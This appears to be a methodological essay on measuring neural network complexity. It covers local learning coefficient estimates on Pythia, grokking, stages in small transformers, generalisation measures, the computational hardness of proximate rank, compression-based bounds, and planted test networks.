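The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). The models had from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and all were trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared to become unstable.

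To quantise a model, they chose a limit m, set any weight beyond ±m to the nearer of the two, and rounded every weight to an evenly spaced grid between −m and m. With m = 0.3 and a spacing of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.17 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3. For each number of grid intervals, they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss. A model's score was the smallest number of intervals that kept the rise in loss to at most 0.5, so a high score means the model is hard to compress. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply at about that point, and other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. This tolerance is generous, because a rise of 0.5 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40% if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

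Within each model, the score rose with the estimated LLC over a wide range of checkpoints. Straight-line fits accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the score (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the preprint gives no rule for excluding them. For two of the smaller models, the quantisation procedure failed at step 90,000.

The preprint is also inconsistent about which quantity is linear in the LLC. According to the formula, the number of bits should be, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals. The introduction reports this relation, but the results section describes the number of intervals itself as linear. The two relations can't both hold exactly, though they would be hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

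The other compression methods gave weaker results:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantisation with the best limit m | Linear over much of training |
| Quantisation with m set to the largest weight | Rising, but with worse linear fits |
| Factorising weight matrices | Mostly rising; flat late in training for the largest model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls, as expected |
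| Noise of the same size for all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads | Not compared, because the loss curves were too rugged |

Factorisation replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix approximated at rank 100 needs about 200,000 weights instead of a million. The researchers factorised selected layers and recorded the fraction of the model's weights that remained when the loss had risen by 0.5. In the small models this fraction was always close to 1, because most of their weights are in the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, which the researchers did not factorise. They suggest that 0.5 may be the wrong tolerance for the 6.9-billion-weight model late in training, because its loss at that stage began to climb steeply only once it had risen by between 1 and 1.5.

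### Training time as a rival explanation

Each linear fit uses checkpoints from a single training run. In most of the models, both the estimated LLC and the number of intervals needed rose smoothly during training, so anything else that rises steadily over a run would also correlate with the quantisation score. The researchers plotted the score against the training step and got similar curves, as they expected. They report no linear fits against the step, so we can't tell whether the LLC tracks the score more closely than the step does. Xu Ouyang and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that low-bit quantisation degrades undertrained language models less.

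The estimator's settings are another reason for caution. The researchers used a strong restoring force (γ = 300), set nβ to 30, and ran four chains of only 100 or 200 steps. By the one-direction calculation given earlier, even a perfect sampler with these settings would count a direction with curvature 10 at half its proper value and would nearly ignore much flatter ones. This may be why the estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, values the researchers call unrealistic. With an LLC of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula for bits per weight gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit for the largest model.

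With nβ at 30, an estimate of 100 also means that the sampled networks had an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained one. This is a far larger increase than quantisation was allowed to cause, and it makes the estimate depend on the trained network's own loss. If the sampled networks had about the same loss at every checkpoint, the estimate would rise by 30 whenever the trained network's loss fell by 1, even if the shape of the loss landscape stayed the same. Reporting the sampled losses separately would show how much of the rise in the LLC comes from the fall in the trained network's loss.

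The researchers acknowledge that the estimates depend on the settings. They kept the settings fixed for each model and compared checkpoints only within that model, hypothesizing that the bias doesn't distort such comparisons. They also cite a 2025 proof by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet that β controls the resolution of the estimate, so a low value gives a coarse picture of the landscape. This is a fair defence of the estimate as a measure of something real, but that quantity may be quite far from the LLC.

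Experiments with quantisation, added noise and SGLD all measure how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed, so we should expect some agreement between them. I think the Pythia results are decent evidence that the estimates capture how fragile a model is. They would be much stronger evidence about complexity if the researchers had compared models with the same loss and amount of training but different LLCs.

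### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves. Researchers call this grokking. Grokking is a useful test because training accuracy hardly changes during the improvement and so can't explain a change in the LLC.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo 53, where 50 + 10 gives 7. The training data contained 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. The researchers estimated the LLC from the training data alone, using the same settings for every network: nβ = 30, γ = 5 and three chains, each with 600 recorded steps after a burn-in of 100.

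Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums increased sharply. Similar curves appeared with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a complex region of parameter space, where the network memorises, to a simpler one, where it generalises.

They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature that takes much less work to estimate. The two curves moved closely together until the end of the transition, so up to that point the LLC added little information beyond the trace. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. The researchers' explanation is that weight decay keeps simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still matter. This is plausible, but they didn't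 test it separately.

The evidence that the final solution is simpler comes from the measured LLC curve rather than from Cullen and colleagues' formulas. For a generic solution that uses all K hidden units, they derive an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2, where p is the modulus. With K = 1,024 and p = 53, this is 80,896. Their formula for the memorising solution gives a lower value, at most 27,136, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the memorising formula holds the incoming weights fixed and counts only the outgoing ones. The generalising solution would have the lower value if it used no more than 343 distinct units. However, the final LLC grew in proportion to the network's width, which Cullen and colleagues take as a sign that wide networks are more than narrow ones with redundant units added.

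Lakkapragada asked whether the LLC could also predict how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on the same task, of which 168 grokked, and estimated the LLC before and after with 500 SGLD steps and γ = 5. Borrowing from the theory of chemical reactions, he hypothesized that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The logarithm of the waiting time did vary with that change, but a straight-line fit had a low R². The sign of the relationship is also unclear, because the formula as printed predicts a rising line if the effective temperature is positive, but he counts a falling line as support. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which he didn't measure.

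He repeated the test on 60 tiny networks that learn to store several features in a few dimensions and pass through a series of sudden changes. The slope of the line reversed sign when he used a different method to detect those changes, and he called the result inconclusive.

In another experiment, he trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, on data that varied in r dimensions. The estimated LLC rose almost perfectly linearly with r (R² = 0.998). But he also made the narrow layer r units wide, so the number of weights rose linearly with r too. The LLC could have risen because the data got harder, because the network got bigger, or both.

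### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide training into stages without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained two transformers, a language model with about 3 million weights and a smaller model with about 50,000 that learned a regression task. Each sequence in that task contains examples of a different linear rule, and the network has to infer the rule from them to predict the next value.

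The researchers estimated the LLC with SGLD throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off. The parameters along the way weren't local minima, as the definition of the LLC requires, but the estimates were stable when the restoring force was strong enough. Each run had five stages. The researchers then searched for changes in the network that coincided with them:

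| Network | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use position |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to look at the previous token; LLC falls |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Learns to continue patterns seen earlier in the text |
| | after 17,000 | None found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts zero |
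| | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; LLC falls |
| | after 320,000 | None found |

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the language model's fourth stage, pairs of heads completed an induction circuit. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared earlier in a text, this circuit helps the network predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada".

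This is good evidence that the LLC curve responds to large changes in a network. Other training seeds gave similar divisions, and for the regression network, statistics of the Hessian didn't show the same clear boundaries. But the researchers fixed the boundaries first and looked for matching changes afterwards. Networks change in many ways during training, so a long enough search will often find a match. It is reassuring that they found none in the last stage of either run, but a stronger test would list the changes to look for before anyone looked at the LLC.

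A rise in the estimate means that random disturbances of a given kind raise the loss more than before. We can't tell from this which mechanism the network has learned. The researchers had to examine attention patterns to identify the induction circuit, and Neel Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer a small transformer to find the algorithm it used for modular addition.

The LLC can fall without the network finding a better solution. In grokking, it fell as the networks got better on new data, but in the regression transformer, it fell while predictions improved on typical sequences and got worse on unusually large inputs. During these stages, many weights in a layer that rescales the network's internal signals went to zero, so other weights no longer affected the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. Their only explanation for the drop in the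 language model's third stage is a possible interaction between attention heads.

The theory that motivated the stages mostly predicts rises in complexity, because accuracy matters more relative to simplicity as the number of examples grows. A fall in complexity at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation of these stages is an open problem. They also say that future work should look for a causal link. The title of the journal version, published in 2025, replaces "Drives" with "and".

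### Predicting performance on new data

Before anyone estimated the LLC of large networks, researchers had compared other complexity measures as predictors of generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. The main set had 2,187 networks, one for every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters, such as depth, width and learning rate. The researchers stopped training each network at the same low loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted generalisation.

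They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on new data and the error on training data. The score is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. A measure can score well just by reflecting one training choice, so they also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in only one choice, and averaged the results over all seven choices.

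| Measure | All networks | One choice at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Hypothetical measure that reflects depth only | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| True gap with noise of 0.02 added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The sharpness measure is based on the largest disturbance, in proportion to each weight, that the network can withstand in the worst direction before its training error exceeds 10%. It beat every norm in the table, while the bound based on spectral norms, which comes from a proven theorem, usually ranked networks the wrong way round. The second column matters because the hypothetical measure, which uses only the networks' depth, scores nearly as well as the path norm on all networks.

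The experiment also shows how easily differences in loss can affect the results. Although all the networks had reached nearly the same training loss, the small remaining differences had a correlation of 0.15 with the gap. In the Pythia runs, the researchers compared checkpoints from very different points in training and did not correct for the loss.

Dziugaite and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) against judging measures by their average performance. A theory that claims to explain generalisation should work in every kind of experiment, but a measure that always fails in one kind out of ten can still have a good average. They therefore examined each measure across the whole range of settings and found that none did better than a coin flip in its worst setting. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. The effects of changes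 in width and depth were hard for all of them to predict, although some measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds, which use random disturbances of the weights, worked well in a large fraction of the settings. Norms did best when the learning rate changed.

Both comparisons predate the SGLD estimator of 2023, so neither includes the LLC. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 described here don't make up for this, because they mostly track the LLC during training instead of ranking a large, varied set of finished networks. When Cullen and colleagues compared finished networks, the LLC grew in proportion to width, although networks of every width generalised. In the classifiers of Jiang and colleagues, wider networks tended to have slightly smaller generalisation gaps. If the LLC also grew in proportion to width in those classifiers, it would rank networks of different widths in the wrong order, just as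 the number of weights does.

Lakkapragada mentions a similar case in a footnote, without giving the data. On a sine-wave regression problem, a wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower LLC than a simple model that generalised. He points out that singular learning theory predicts this, because the wide network is so degenerate. His explanation is reasonable, but the result means a low LLC isn't a sign of good generalisation when the architectures differ.

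### Independence and tuning

A small group of researchers produced much of this evidence. Daniel Murfet co-wrote the transformer study, the Pythia study and the paper that introduced the SGLD estimator, and Lau and Hoogland each co-wrote two of the three. This overlap is normal in a young field and doesn't make the results wrong. Grokking is the best replicated case, since Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob reported a similar link between the LLC and generalisation in 2023, before Cullen and colleagues did. But Cullen and colleagues used software that Hoogland and others had written, so a flaw in the sampler could affect several studies.

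Researchers also tend to tune the sampler on the networks they want to measure. Lakkapragada tuned it for numerical stability, and the Pythia researchers varied the step size with model size, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.000003 for the largest. Some tuning is unavoidable, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, and comparisons between models of different sizes mean little if the settings change with size. Cullen and colleagues took a better approach. They fixed the settings and drew no conclusions from the absolute values. An even better approach would be to choose settings by a rule that works on networks with known LLCs, then apply that rule to the networks being measured.

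None of these experiments measured proximate rank, so they can't show whether it agrees with the LLC in trained networks. The quantisation test in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* comes closest to measuring it. Except for weights beyond the limit m, rounding moves each weight by at most half the grid spacing, so the quantised model lies within a fixed uniform distance of the original, as proximate rank requires. But rounding isn't designed to merge or remove hidden units, and a model that tolerates a coarse grid may still need all of them.

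## What the hardness results change for theory and for experiments

A short certificate can prove that a network's proximate rank is at most 40, but unless NP = coNP, there is in general no short certificate that the rank is more than 40. Bounding the proximate rank is NP-complete, so if every true lower bound of this kind had a short certificate, every problem in NP would also be in coNP, and the two classes would be equal.

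A failed search for a simpler nearby network therefore doesn't prove that none exists, and we can't tell which of two networks is simpler by comparing their upper bounds. If the greedy algorithm of Farrugia-Roberts returns an upper bound of 90 for one network and 120 for another, the second may still have the lower proximate rank.

Some networks do have short proofs of a lower bound on their proximate rank. Suppose a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both larger than ε in absolute value, and every other unit differs from it by more than 2ε in incoming weight or bias, even after a sign change. Then no parameter change of at most ε can make this unit constant, merge it with another or cancel it. The number of these isolated units is therefore such a bound, and we can count them with about h² comparisons. The bound is weak when many units are close together, which is when compression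 could help most.

For other measures the asymmetry is reversed, so a short certificate proves complexity, while simplicity is hard to prove. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which input variables we can remove from a fixed system without changing its decisions. If every combination of values can occur, two cases that differ only in one variable and lead to different decisions prove that the variable is necessary. To prove that it is unnecessary, we have to rule out every such pair, which is coNP-complete when a logical circuit defines the system.

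### Generalisation bounds need only an upper bound

Many theorems about generalisation use the length of a description of the network, and any valid description will do. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give a standard bound of this kind. For a classifier with a code of L bits and n independent training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

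The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far one fixed classifier's error on n examples can be from its true error. We don't know in advance which classifier training will produce, so we divide the allowed failure probability δ among all the possible ones, and a classifier with an L-bit code word gets a share of 2^(−L)δ. If no code word is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ, and the bound holds for all the classifiers at once. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data.

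For example, suppose a tanh network with one input and 1,000 hidden units classifies inputs by the sign of its output. We have 50,000 training examples and set δ to 0.05. A network with r hidden units has 3r + 1 weights and biases. Describing the network with 16 bits for each of these and 16 bits for r takes 16·(3r + 2) bits.

| Network we describe | Hidden units | Bits | Added to the training error |
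|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest one nearby | 40 | 1,952 | 11.6 percentage points |
| One that a fast algorithm finds | 90 | 4,352 | 17.4 percentage points |
| Original | 1,000 | 48,032 | 57.7 percentage points |

Missing the best compression loosens the guarantee by about six percentage points here, but the guarantee is still valid and far better than the one for the original network. The penalty grows only with the square root of the code length. In the worst case, though, the fast algorithm finds no reduction, and we have only the guarantee for the original network (last row).

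A more awkward limitation is that the bound applies to the compressed network and may not hold for the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by adding a term for the measured difference in loss between the two. For classifiers, we can instead add an upper bound on the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 2% of 10,000 fresh inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a true rate of at most 3.2% with 95% confidence. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels. If we had fresh labelled examples, we could test the original directly and wouldn't need the compression argument.

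For language models, Qiu and colleagues use a related bound on the loss per token of a smoothed version of the model's predictions. The bound adds at least C·ln V + √(2C) to the training loss, where V is the number of different tokens and C is roughly L·ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, with the code length L in bits. With 50,000 different tokens and 20 training tokens per weight, a code of 4 bits per weight adds at least 2.0 nats, and a code of 1 bit per weight adds at least 0.64. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats.

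Requential coding, which describes a student network through the data it learned from, used about 1 bit per weight. The resulting generalisation bounds were tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy, and they improved as the models grew. But the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher it imitates. The code also includes information that the student learned early and later forgot, so the shortest description may be much shorter. The bound still holds in that case, but it might be possible to tighten it.

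### Claims that a network is the simplest, or contains nothing else

Some theories propose that training prefers the simplest network that fits the data. Testing such a theory requires measuring a network's complexity, although stating it does not. To confirm that a trained network is the simplest possible, we would have to prove a lower bound, showing that no simpler network fits the data as well. Finding one simpler network that does would be enough to refute the claim.

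A weaker claim, that one training method tends to produce simpler networks than another, is easier to investigate. But a difference in upper bounds might only mean that the compression algorithm works better on one kind of network. Upper bounds can still be informative on average. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the part of the prequential code length attributed to learning had correlations above 0.9 with the generalisation gap on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This supports using it to predict the gap, but doesn't establish which of two particular networks is simpler.

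Claims that a network contains no further mechanism are harder to support. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a set of units and connections that seems to produce it. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), different ways of doing the analysis can give different circuits for the same behaviour, so finding one circuit doesn't rule out others.

For example, we can take a ReLU network that we understand completely and add to its output the satisfiability network from the reduction for equivalence checking. The satisfiability network outputs zero everywhere unless its formula is satisfiable, so the combined network has a second mechanism exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A single input that triggers the mechanism proves that it exists, but proving that it doesn't exist requires proving the formula unsatisfiable, and not all unsatisfiable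 formulas have short proofs unless NP = coNP. Testing on samples can't replace such a proof, because the mechanism may respond only in a tiny region around one assignment of 100 variables.

Simas shows how much the range of inputs can matter in an ordinary classifier. The classifier reads images of digits divided into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were necessary on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could establish the second number by comparing its leaves, which together cover every input. Without such structure, a claim that "the other blocks don't matter" should state which inputs it was checked on.

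### Definitions that avoid some of the difficulty

If P ≠ NP and units can cancel, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to approximate the proximate rank within any finite factor. For example, no fast algorithm can always answer "yes" when the proximate rank is at most r and "no" when it is above 2r, even if either answer is allowed in between.

A gap in the radius is more useful. The following argument is not in Farrugia-Roberts's preprint. Suppose that merging is the only way to remove units at radius ε. We go through the units in order and start a new group whenever a unit differs by more than 2ε, in some incoming weight or in the bias, from every unit that started an earlier group. Two units that start groups can't merge at radius ε, so there are at most as many groups as the proximate rank at ε. But every unit is within 2ε of the one that started its group, so we can merge each group at radius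 2ε. Therefore

proximate rank at 2ε ≤ number of groups ≤ proximate rank at ε.

This procedure quickly distinguishes networks with a proximate rank of at most r at radius ε from those whose proximate rank is above r at 2ε. It works for any number of inputs, even though the best-known guarantees on the number of groups at a single radius are useless for networks with many inputs. It also gives a lower bound on the proximate rank at ε. In the earlier four-unit example, where the greedy algorithm returned 4 instead of 1, this procedure returns 1.

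Cancellation can still make the problem hard. In the construction based on the partition problem, the two outer units can't merge at any radius below 2ε, so with large enough outgoing weights the problem stays hard for any gap in the radius smaller than a factor of two. At 2ε the outer units can merge, and the construction no longer shows whether the problem is hard.

An average-case theorem could state that, for a fixed architecture, data set, training procedure and radius, a certain fast algorithm finds the proximate rank with high probability. Even if someone proved such a theorem, it wouldn't cover a network deliberately built to hide a mechanism.

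We can also define complexity as the result a particular algorithm finds with a fixed amount of computation, as epiplexity does with a time limit. One example is the lowest greedy bound over 100 random orders of the hidden units. This value is easy to compute, but "nothing simpler" then means only that the procedure found nothing simpler. That is easy to verify, but much weaker than the claim that nothing simpler exists.

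Under such a definition, the result depends on the budget. Qiu and colleagues found that larger language models compressed to fewer bits than smaller ones at the same loss. They attribute part of this difference to the extra computation the larger models use during compression, and suggest that the smaller models might compress further with more computation. A fair comparison between networks therefore has to control the compression budget as well as the loss.

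In one experiment with AI research agents, failing to find a short description of a model was good evidence that it had overfitted, though not proof. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had one agent develop models using scores on a validation set. A second agent then tried to match each result from a very short prompt and the training data alone. Prompts of 32 tokens were usually enough. When the researchers deliberately induced overfitting to the validation set, failure to reproduce a result flagged every overfitted model, but also 9% of the others.

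### A planted test

To find out how well a method works, we can build networks whose answer we know and hide the construction from the method. For one-hidden-layer tanh networks, the test has five steps:

1. Choose an incompressible network with r hidden units.
2. Split each unit into several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original one, and reverse all the signs in some copies. The function and the rank stay the same.
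3. Add independent random noise between −ε and ε to every weight and bias.
4. Shuffle the units, and give the method only the noisy network and ε.
5. Divide the method's upper bound by r. A lower score is better.

The network from step 2 has rank r and lies within ε of the noisy one, so the proximate rank is at most r. It may be lower, because the noise can happen to allow a better compression or the original units may already be close together. A good method can therefore score below 1.

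Suppose ε = 0.1 and the original units, written as (outgoing weight, incoming weight, bias), are (3, 1, 0.5) and (−2, 2, −1). The table shows one way to split them and add noise.

| Original unit | Copy | Copy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.5) | (1.8, 1, 0.5) | (1.86, 1.07, 0.44) |
| | (−1.2, −1, −0.5) | (−1.13, −0.92, −0.53) |
| (−2, 2, −1) | (0.7, 2, −1) | (0.62, 2.08, −1.05) |
| | (−2.7, 2, −1) | (−2.74, 1.91, −0.98) |

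The greedy algorithm returns 4, so its score is 2. After the sign change, the incoming weights of the first pair are 1.07 and 0.92. They differ by 0.15, but the algorithm puts units in the same group only if they differ by at most 0.1. The second pair fails in the same way. We can fix this by changing the algorithm slightly so that a unit can join a group as long as the whole group spans at most 2ε in incoming weight and in bias. We can then move the units to the middle of the span, and the bound is 2.

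If the noise is uniform, two copies of a unit differ by at most ε in a given coordinate with probability 3/4, and in both coordinates with probability 9/16. For 100 well-separated units, each split in two, the greedy algorithm will therefore return about 144 on average, while the modified version will return 100.

The proximate rank is exactly r if the original units are more than 4ε apart, even after sign changes, and if, in absolute value, their incoming weights are above 2ε and their outgoing weights are above 2ε times the number of copies. Noise then can't bring different units close enough to merge or make all the copies of one unit cancel. Grouping is easiest on these networks, so a demanding test should also include units that are closer together and groups whose outgoing weights nearly cancel, even though r is then only an upper bound.

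The closest precedent comes from research on pruning. Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, hid small subnetworks that solve a task inside larger random networks and tested whether pruning algorithms could find them. They matched each planted unit to a similar existing one and adjusted the scale. If they had simply overwritten some units, the subnetwork would have been trivial to detect, because its weights have to be much larger than those around it.

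None of the algorithms that prune in a single pass found subnetworks as sparse as the planted ones. One algorithm reached that sparsity on a classification task after repeated rounds of pruning and training. Fischer and Burkholz concluded that the failures were probably due to the algorithms, since a good sparse subnetwork existed. Without the planted solution, they could not have told whether an algorithm was weak or the network had no such subnetwork.

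Planted cases can be easier than natural ones, as researchers already know from satisfiability and related puzzles. To plant a solution, they choose an assignment and then add only constraints that it satisfies. This can bias the puzzle towards the planted assignment and so reveal it, as *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) explains. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) describes "quiet" planting, which leaves most statistical properties of the puzzles unchanged. But *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (2023) notes that the guarantees of quiet planting hold only for typical, very large instances, so small benchmarks may still be easy.

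The planted networks above have similar weaknesses. Their noise is independent and never exceeds ε, whereas training can produce pairs of units with huge, opposite outgoing weights, or redundancy spread over many units. We could make the test more realistic by starting from a trained narrow network and matching the sizes and spacing of the weights to those in trained wide networks. A method that fails the original, easier test is unlikely to be reliable on trained networks, but passing it doesn't show that a method is reliable on them.

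Training can also produce redundant units. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) describes wide "student" networks that learn approximate duplicates of a known "teacher" network's units when trained to imitate it. Clustering the units of several students can recover the teacher's. These students are more natural test cases, but a student is not guaranteed to lie within ε of a parameter with the teacher's rank, so the teacher's rank may not be an upper bound on the student's proximate rank.

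### What a paper should report

A complexity value is hard to interpret without the following details:

- The quantity, and whether it describes the function, the parameter, its neighbourhood or the training procedure. If it depends on data, the paper should say which data.
- Whether the number is exact, an upper bound, a lower bound or an estimate. If it comes from a compressed network, the paper should also measure how much that network differs from the original.
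- The scale. For proximate rank this is the radius, and for compression it is the allowed rise in loss. For the LLC it includes the inverse temperature β, the strength of the restoring force, the step size and the length of the chains.
- Calibration on networks with known answers, such as planted networks or deep linear networks, using the same rule for choosing settings. For the LLC of large transformers, a comparison with compression, as in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, is a partial substitute.
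- How much the result changes with the random seed, the order of the units and reasonable changes to the settings, including whether the ranking of the networks changes. The paper should also count the failed runs.

A useful report of proximate rank might read as follows, with invented numbers: "The proximate rank at radius 0.001 is between 35 and 212 out of 1,000 hidden units. The lower bound is the number of isolated units, and the upper bound is the lowest greedy result from 100 random orders. On planted networks of the same size, the upper bound was between 1.1 and 1.4 times the planted rank." A reader could see from such a report how simple the network has been shown to be and how much simpler it might be.
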